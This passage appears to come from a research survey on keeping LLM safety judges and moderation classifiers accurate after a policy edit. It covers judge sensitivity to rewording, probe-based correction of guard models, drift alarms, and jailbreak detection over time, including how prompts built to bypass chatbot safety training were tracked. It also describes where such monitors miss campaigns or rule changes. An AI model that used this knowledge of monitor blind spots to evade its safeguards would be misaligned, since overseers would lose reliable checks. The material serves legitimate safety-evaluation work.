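### Labels that change with the wording

A new policy differs from the old one in wording, layout and meaning, and a judge may react to all three. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated these effects. They gave judges records of AI agents at work and asked whether each was safe under a written policy. They then reran the same prompt, reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording was equivalent. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The two middle columns show changes beyond those caused by rerunning the prompt.

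| Judge | Same prompt rerun | All equivalent rewordings | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as any rewording, and nearly all of those changes went from unsafe to safe. This seems to contradict their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The cosmetic effect is still a serious problem for an operator trying to measure an edit that reclassifies 3% of traffic. It will probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. But for the four smaller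 judges, rewording changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts even on cases the researchers classed as clear.

Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review notes, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. New policies usually include such details, so the operator should remove them from both texts. A third run with a reworded copy of the old policy, like the rewording test for classifiers, would measure how often verdicts change when only the wording does. Lu and colleagues also warn that sensitivity to wording makes it harder to enforce policies consistently across versions.

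### Disagreement as a warning about the policy

Judges may also disagree because the new rule is unclear. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had a panel of models decide whether responses complied with a rule. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when the panel is unanimous and highest when it splits evenly. They then borrowed two remedies from law, rewriting rules that caused disagreement, as an agency clarifies a vague statute, and telling the models how to interpret the rules. Both made the panel more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, but consistency doesn't guarantee that the models read the rule as its drafters intended.

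Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) focus on cases near the boundary in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They give a language model two versions of a policy and ask for cases that comply with one but violate the other. Simulated raters with different backgrounds then decide whether each policy permits each case. If a share x of the raters say a policy permits a case, the case's disagreement score is 4x(1 − x). The policy's score is the average over all cases. A case that 24 of 30 raters permit scores 0.64, and an even split scores 1. An operator could use the old and new policy texts as the two versions, and the generated cases would also serve as test items for the edit.

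Across 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people. That is good enough to suggest which clauses need attention, but not to certify that a text is clear. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings were in nearly the reverse of the correct order. A single verdict gives no sign of ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", which assumes one correct answer.

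### Combining a few expert labels with many judge labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as a direct estimate of the base rate, then adjusts that estimate with the judge's labels:

base rate = expert rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

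Suppose experts read 1,000 random posts and find 38 violations, or 3.8%. The judge flags 4.1% of the same posts but 4.36% of a much larger sample, so the small sample seems to contain slightly too few violations. Adding the 0.26-point difference, multiplied by a λ of 0.77, raises the estimate to 4.0%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's bias affects both of its rates equally and cancels out.

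A good choice of λ gives the judge more influence when it agrees closely with the experts. On the invented platform, the best value is 0.77, which gives a standard error of 0.37 points, lower than with the experts alone or the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this gain as an effective sample size, which here is about 2,850 for the 1,000 expert labels. At a base rate of 1%, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.25 points, still lower than with the experts alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction did worse than the experts alone.

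The method needs expert labels on a random sample of current traffic, or on a sample with known selection probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if violations are more common in the expert set than in the traffic. Suppose half the items in the expert set are violations, as in many gold sets. The judge would mark 43% of the items as violations, and with λ at 1 the estimate would be 50% + 4.36% − 43%, or 11.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still return 4% if the judge's error rates were the same on the gold set as on traffic. The better method therefore depends on how the operator's expert-labeled items were sampled.

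Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, collect more expert labels on items where the judges' predictions leave the most uncertainty, rather than choosing items uniformly at random. They then reweight the results to keep them unbiased. Their method also selects the items that justify the cost of a more expensive judge.

### Testing while labels arrive

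Ordinary confidence intervals, including those from prediction-powered inference, are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who checks the result after every batch of labels, and stops when it looks significant, will raise too many false alarms. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that allows repeated checking. It treats evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed. Wealth starts at 1, and each batch multiplies it by a payoff that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that wealth ever passes 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

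For a policy edit, the test would work like this:

1. Collect a small batch of posts with new labels and a larger batch without labels.
2. Fit a simple model to the labeled posts and use it to predict labels for the others.
3. Calculate a score that rises with the number of predicted violations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on many artificial batches drawn from data under the old rule.
5. Divide the real score by the average over all the batches, including the real one, and multiply the gambler's wealth by the result.

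If the payoff were 1.2 every time, wealth would pass 20 after 17 batches.

Unlabeled traffic alone can't reveal a changed rule, but the model in step 2 has learned from new labels. If the mix of posts hasn't changed, a persistent excess of predicted violations must come from a new relation between posts and labels. An inaccurate model makes the test slower but does not cause extra false alarms.

Tenzer and colleagues simulated a rule change with one yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no label. They ran the simulation 500 times, with 500 steps per run, and each step added 15 labeled and 135 unlabeled items. Their test detected the change more often than likelihood-ratio tests or a sequential version of prediction-powered inference, whether the feature was strongly or weakly related to the label. Adding their test to a combination of the other tests also helped, most when the relation was weak.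 They then tested whether one real language model was more accurate than another on at least one of two sets of math problems. With 10 labeled and 90 unlabeled items per step, their test again did best.

An operator could use the test to check whether an edit announced as a clarification has changed how reviewers label posts. If an LLM judge's verdict is the feature, the judge must keep the same prompt, because switching to the new policy text would change the mix of verdicts even if the posts stayed the same. The mix would also change once people start adapting their posts to the new policy. The operator also has to estimate the old distribution from past data, and any error in that estimate can raise the false alarm rate.

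The version in the simulations tests for an increase in violations, so detecting a new exemption would require a score that rises when violations fall. It would also be slower when violations are rare. On the invented platform, a random batch of 15 posts contains 0.6 violations on average even under the new policy, so the operator would need much larger batches than those in the simulations.

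## Monitoring and repair after the update

After adapting a classifier to a new policy, an operator still needs to notice when it starts to fail, because people adjust to the new rule and new kinds of abuse appear. Reviewers can label only a small part of each day's traffic, so many monitoring tools estimate errors from the classifier's own outputs. These estimates can be accurate while the rule stays the same, but they don't change when the policy is edited, so the operator has to reset them with new labels.

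### Accuracy estimates from the classifier's confidence

If a classifier is calibrated, its scores imply an error rate. An unflagged post with a score of 2% has a 2% chance of being a missed violation, so the scores of all unflagged posts add up to the expected number of missed violations. Similarly, the classifier's average confidence in its decisions estimates its accuracy.

On the invented platform, the 5,420 posts in the medium band have scores of 1.5% and the 91,820 in the low band have scores of 0.02%. These scores add up to about 100 missed violations per 100,000 posts, or 0.1% of traffic, which is correct under the old policy. The edit doesn't change the posts or their scores, so the estimate stays at 0.1%, but missed violations now make up 2.2% of traffic. The recall estimate also stays at 90%, although true recall is now 45%.

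Garg and colleagues proposed a variant, average thresholded confidence, that doesn't treat scores as probabilities. The operator measures the classifier's error rate on old labeled items, then sets a confidence threshold so that the share of those items below it equals the error rate. The estimated error rate for new traffic is the share of new items below that threshold. In tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The tests involved changes such as corrupted pictures and unfamiliar subgroups, which can lower a classifier's confidence along with its accuracy. A policy edit lowers accuracy without changing confidence, so on the platform the estimated error rate would stay at 1.96% while the true rate rose to 3.16%.

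In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) warns that performance estimates based on a classifier's confidence are typically too high after a rule change, when the operator most needs an accurate figure. In a test on fraud data, label-free indicators missed changes that affected only the rule, as Solozobov's monitors had on consumer loans.

After refitting its scores with new labels, the platform estimates that missed violations make up 2.2% of traffic. This estimate is correct on the day the definition changes, but it stays accurate only while each score corresponds to the same probability of violation under the new definition.

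### Reversing verdicts that are probably wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe a method that both corrects an existing classifier and monitors it. Many guard models are general language models with extra safety training, and their internal states can contain information that their verdicts ignore. The method uses this information in five steps:

1. Label a set of examples under the operator's own policy. People can do this, but Sandoval and Topcu used an LLM judge, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items.
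2. Run the existing classifier on the examples. Save each verdict together with the classifier's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.
3. Fit two probes, which are simple linear models that take the internal state as input. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.
4. Calibrate each probe with Platt scaling on a separate set of labeled examples.
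5. For each new item, apply the probe that matches the verdict, and reverse the verdict if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

The "regimes" in the method's name are the two verdicts. Each needs its own probe because the same evidence affects them in opposite ways. A hint of a threat makes a "safe" verdict less likely to be right and an "unsafe" verdict more likely, but a single linear probe has to give that hint the same weight in both cases.

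A shared calibration curve can also misstate the accuracy of both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose that 80% of the items with a certain probe score have "safe" verdicts, 90% of which are right, and the other 20% have "unsafe" verdicts, 60% of which are right. A shared curve would give every item an 84% chance of being right, which is 6 points too low for the first group and 24 points too high for the second. In practice, separate probes mattered much more than separate curves. Separate probes produced better agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons that Sandoval and Topcu ran, while adding separate curves changed the average by less than 0.03 points.

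The table gives results, as percentages, for three classifiers on two public datasets of prompts and responses. Adherence is the share of verdicts that agree with the judge's labels. The caught share is the proportion of violations missed by the classifier that the probes then caught.

| Dataset | Classifier | Adherence, before → after | Caught share | Allowed items blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
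| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70.3 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 80.6 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 34.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29.1 | 3.8 → 2.6 |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 54.6 | 0.5 → 2.8 |

Adherence rose in all six pairs, but in three the method also blocked more allowed items. This tradeoff would be worse on real traffic, where violations are much rarer than in these datasets. If the probes changed the invented platform's error rates as much as they changed Llama Guard 3's on PKU-SafeRLHF, they would catch about 1,550 of the 2,200 missed violations in every 100,000 posts. They would also wrongly flag about 3,000 more allowed posts, so overall adherence would fall. The operator would need to correct the probes'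 estimates for the lower base rate.

The probes also learn the judge's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the same verdicts with human labels, agreement rose in four pairs and fell in two. The larger drop was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%.

Much of the benefit comes from information that the classifier's score leaves out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, probes that used only the score caught 22% of the violations Llama Guard 3 missed, compared with 70% for probes that used its internal state. Probes that used only the words of the prompt and response also did worse than the internal-state probes in every pair. An operator who rents a classifier and sees only its scores would therefore get much less from this method.

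### A clause that two classifiers had never learned

One of Sandoval and Topcu's tests resembles a policy edit. Their policy prohibited an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response itself contained nothing harmful. WildGuard had been trained on this rule, but Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, these two classifiers had about 12 points lower recall on the added clause than on the rules they had been trained on. The probes raised recall on the added clause to within 1.8 points of the classifiers' recall on the original rules. On WildGuardMix, the probes also raised recall but did not close the gap. WildGuard already caught 91% of these violations on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the probes added almost nothing.

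These results suggest that a classifier's internal state can help it enforce a rule outside its training, at least when the rule is related to what it has already learned. But the probes learned the clause from labeled examples, about 13,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 for WildGuardMix, and not from the policy text. Probes the invented platform had fitted before its edit would keep reversing verdicts to match the old policy, so the operator would have to relabel the examples and fit the probes again. The test also covers only one clause, so it provides little evidence about exemptions or entirely new categories.

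The probes depend on the classifier's internal states, so they need refitting if the classifier changes too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that safety classifiers built on another model's representations can fail when those representations shift by only 1% to 2%, and that the classifiers' confidence then becomes meaningless. A company that releases a new policy and a new model together should expect to refit everything.

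### How the alarm works

The probes' estimates can also help monitor the classifier. Averaging them over current traffic gives an estimated error rate for each kind of verdict, as with average confidence. A rise in the estimated error rate for "safe" verdicts suggests that the classifier is missing more violations. The flag rate can't show this because missed violations look like allowed traffic.

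Sandoval and Topcu detect such increases with a cumulative-sum test. For each verdict, they count how often a probe gives the verdict less than a 50% chance of being right, and separately how often it gives less than a 95% chance. Each count has a normal rate p₀, measured on ordinary traffic, and a higher rate p₁ that the test should detect. After each item, the test updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + step)

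Each item changes the total by log(p₁/p₀) if its estimate is below the cut-off and by log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it isn't. Suppose the normal rate of low estimates, p₀, is 5% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 8%, p₁. Each low estimate then adds 0.47 to the total, and every other item subtracts 0.03. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall back to zero. At 8%, it rises by about 0.008 per item on average, so it would take about 620 items to reach an alarm level of 5. Sandoval and Topcu chose their alarm levels by replaying ordinary traffic 4,000 times.

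The alarm was tested on WildGuardMix traffic with Llama Guard 3. Ten categories of harm were left out of the probes' training and then introduced into the traffic one at a time. Each category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the category first appeared, about 420 of them in that category.

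The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on ordinary traffic. A much simpler monitor did about as well, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the classifier's scores with that on ordinary traffic. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a somewhat later median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. Average thresholded confidence, which Sandoval and Topcu adapted for continuous monitoring, raised a false alarm in all 90 ordinary runs because slightly more items than expected had low confidence.

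All of these tests changed the traffic and kept the rule the same. They show that the alarm can detect new kinds of harmful content, but not whether it can detect an edited rule.

### The audit and the acceptance gate

When the alarm goes off, the operator labels 300 recent items and uses them to refit the probes. The new probes are then tested on another 300 labeled items that were not used in the refitting. They pass if recall is no more than 5 points lower than before the alarm and the false positive rate is no more than 5 points higher. If they fail, the operator labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times in all. If every attempt fails, the operator has to retrain the classifier itself.

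This procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels, including those for the gate. But recall improved in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes. It stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, so the old probes would probably have passed the gate in many of those cases. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, the procedure repaired 87 episodes.

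Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier for one of the episodes that had failed. Retraining raised the classifier's own recall from 76.3% to 82.5%, but also raised its false positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. Refitting the probes afterward lowered the false positive rate to 3.1%, with a recall of 79.1%. However, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard on a larger test set, so the earlier failure was partly due to the small size of the gate.

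A gate this small would be even less reliable on the invented platform. A random sample of 300 posts would contain about 12 violations under the new policy, so a measured recall of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 12 points. The 5-point tolerance on the false positive rate is also far too loose when violations are rare. It would allow 4,800 more wrongly flagged posts in every 100,000, more than the number of violations.

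After a policy edit, the operator would have to change this procedure in two ways. The refits that Sandoval and Topcu describe in detail add a few hundred new labels to the original training set. If the original labels followed the old policy, similar items in the combined set would have conflicting labels, so the operator would first have to relabel the original items that the edit reclassified. The operator would also have to set a new standard for the gate, because recall measured under the old policy doesn't show how well a classifier should do under the new one.

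After repeated repairs, the monitor can miss a new campaign. Sandoval and Topcu ran five chains of campaigns, adding each repaired category to the definition of normal traffic before introducing the next. The longest chain completed four repairs. Three chains ended when a repair failed, and two ended because a new campaign didn't set off the alarm. In those two chains, campaign material had come to make up 43% and 54% of the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the last campaign was harmless. An operator can avoid this by labeling a small random sample on a fixed schedule.

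### Retraining on recent content

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors five things: the wording of comments, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any measure crosses its threshold, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the model.

In one test, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older news comments and applied it to comments from 2017. Their measure of change in wording was 0.08, well below its threshold of 0.30, even though identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2. They conclude that monitoring general changes in text is not enough. But only measures that used the dataset's labels crossed their thresholds. Measures that needed no labels, including uncertainty and predicted toxicity, hardly changed. For live use, where those labels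 are missing, they suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signals instead, but they didn't test these substitutes.

One retraining method selects 800 labeled examples. Most are toxic comments that the model scored low, and the rest are harmless comments that it scored high and comments near the decision boundary. Retraining on these examples raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8% on news comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult hate speech. However, accuracy on DynaHate reached only 60.1%, while flagging everything would be right about 55% of the time.

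Xin and colleagues also report that their selection beat 800 examples chosen at random in equal numbers from each class. That comparison is doubtful, because their figures for recall and missed comments imply that half the news comments were toxic when they tested their own method and only a third when they tested random selection. They say they didn't test policy changes, but their method could still be useful after one, because newly banned items with low scores are the ones the classifier most needs to be trained on. The operator would first have to label those items under the new policy.

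Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, retrained a classifier without any new human labels. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training, and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised recall over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Recall was as high as when they retrained it on correct labels.

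Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could label each week's prompts almost perfectly. It worked less well when the detector started with only one week of labeled data. Recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and 95.6% with monthly retraining. With correct labels instead of the detector's own, recall stayed at 99.8%.

Piet and colleagues state their main assumption, which is that a prompt's correct label never changes. A policy edit breaks this assumption, and self-training would then reinforce the old policy. On the invented platform, 3,000 of every 100,000 posts are newly banned, and the classifier flags 900 of them. Each week, it would label the other 2,100 "allowed" and train on those labels. An operator who uses self-training should therefore stop it when an edit takes effect and restart it only after training the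 classifier on new labels.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor to catch new types of jailbreak. It replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether a chatbot answers them. This tests what the prompt does instead of how closely it resembles earlier attacks. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of about 1%, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2%. However, the monitor caught some new types that the detector had missed. The monitor uses OpenAI's moderation classifier to decide which answers are harmful, so it inherits that classifier's definition of harm.

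### Learning where the errors are

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to raise an alarm only when a change makes a model less accurate. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then use labeled data to find a cut-off in the predicted error that separates items with large errors from the rest. In live traffic, they track the share of items above the cut-off. The alarm goes off when a lower confidence bound on the current share of large errors exceeds an upper bound on the old share. The operator can check these bounds after every item without raising the false alarm rate above its limit.

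The error predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Across several thousand artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data, where the shifts were real differences between US states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The older, narrower method in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects only changes in the base rate.

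Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that items the second model wrongly marks as errors are no more common in live traffic than they were in the labeled data. They found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, which didn't include a changed rule.

A policy edit can badly break monitoring that uses a second model to predict the classifier's errors. Under the invented platform's old policy, the second model would learn to predict errors in the high band, where 1,860 of 2,760 decisions are wrong. After the edit, only 960 of those decisions are wrong, while errors in the medium band rise from 80 to 1,580. The operator can fix this by retraining the second model on new labels. Until then, the monitoring would still track the high band, and it could miss a real problem or raise an alarm about posts that the classifier now handles correctly.

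### Appeals and user reports

User appeals and reports also help identify classifier errors. A successful appeal suggests that a removal was wrong, and a report confirmed by reviewers suggests that the classifier missed a violation. Because reviewers decide both under the current policy, these signals can reflect a policy change without a separate labeling project.

People who appeal or report are not a random sample of users. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five experiments in which people could flag comments on a mock news site. Participants flagged about half of the abusive comments and were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than of the other side. Real users probably report less. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Ofcom, the British regulator, in which only 20% of internet users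 had reported the last harmful content they saw. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) notes that some people also misuse reports to silence particular groups.

The design of the appeal process also affects appeal statistics. In *AppealMod*, Atreja (2023) tested a system that asks users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. Many users gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of appeals, but they granted about as many as in a control group. The success rate among the appeals they saw would therefore have roughly tripled, although the quality of the original removals hadn't changed.

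*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proposes using these records to bound error rates instead of estimating them. If every successful appeal reveals a wrongful removal, there must be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals, no matter who chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes.

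The same reasoning limits recall. If a platform has removed D posts and later confirmed C reports of violations it had left up, then

recall ≤ D / (D + C)

Suppose the invented platform removes every flagged post, or 2,760 in every 100,000. Under the old policy it misses only 100 violations, so confirmed reports could not lower this limit below 96.5%. Under the new policy it misses 2,200. Once reviewers have confirmed 307 reports, about one in seven of the missed violations, the limit falls below 90%, so the old recall figure no longer holds. The limit is loose, since the true recall is 45%, but the operator can check it daily because later reports can only lower it.

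For this to work, C must include only posts that violated the policy when the platform left them up, and D must include removals by every system that enforces the policy. Otherwise the calculated limit could be too low. If few people report violations, the limit may stay high even when recall is poor, so a high limit doesn't show that the classifier is working.

Policy edits can also distort these counts. After a new exemption, users may win appeals against removals that were correct under the old policy, and Agarwal and colleagues exclude such reversals. A narrower policy reduces the number of removals, which raises the ratio of confirmed reports to removals even if enforcement hasn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking whether removals have fallen before treating a higher ratio as a sign of more errors. The operator should record which version of the policy applied to the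 original decision and which applied to the review.

User appeals produce enough data to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. These totals combine many platforms and policies, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one classifier.

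### Reading an alarm after a policy edit

An alarm from a monitor that doesn't use labels, raised in the weeks after the definition changes, may come from people adapting to the new rule or from something unrelated, such as a news event. The alarm alone doesn't show whether the classifier is doing better or worse.

In the earlier example of adaptation, benign posts replaced half of the borderline posts. Suppose instead that users reword that half so that the posts still break the rule but score like benign ones.

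| Situation | Flag rate | Base rate | Recall | Missed violations per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the edit | 2.76% | 4.0% | 45% | 2,200 |
| Half of borderline posts disappear | 2.33% | 2.5% | 54% | 1,150 |
| Half of borderline posts reworded | 2.33% | 4.0% | 34% | 2,635 |

In the first of the last two cases, the new rule is working, while in the second, people are evading it. Both cases produce the same number of posts in every score band, so any alarm based on the scores would respond identically. Average confidence with the refitted scores would estimate about 2,000 missed violations in both cases.

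Reviewers can find out whether borderline posts have disappeared or people have reworded them by labeling a modest number of unflagged posts. In a random sample of 1,000, they would find about 12 violations if the posts had disappeared and about 27 if people had reworded them. Reports may give an earlier hint, since readers can recognize a reworded threat that the classifier misses. But reports may also rise because the announcement told people they could report such posts.

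The timing of an alarm also helps identify its cause. If a classifier doesn't take the policy text as input, editing the text can't change its scores, so an alarm on the day of the edit is more likely to come from a software change, an unrelated event or an early reaction to the announcement. A policy-conditioned classifier can score identical posts differently as soon as the text changes. The operator can measure this effect by rescoring the previous week's posts with the new text, and then use those scores as the monitor's new baseline.
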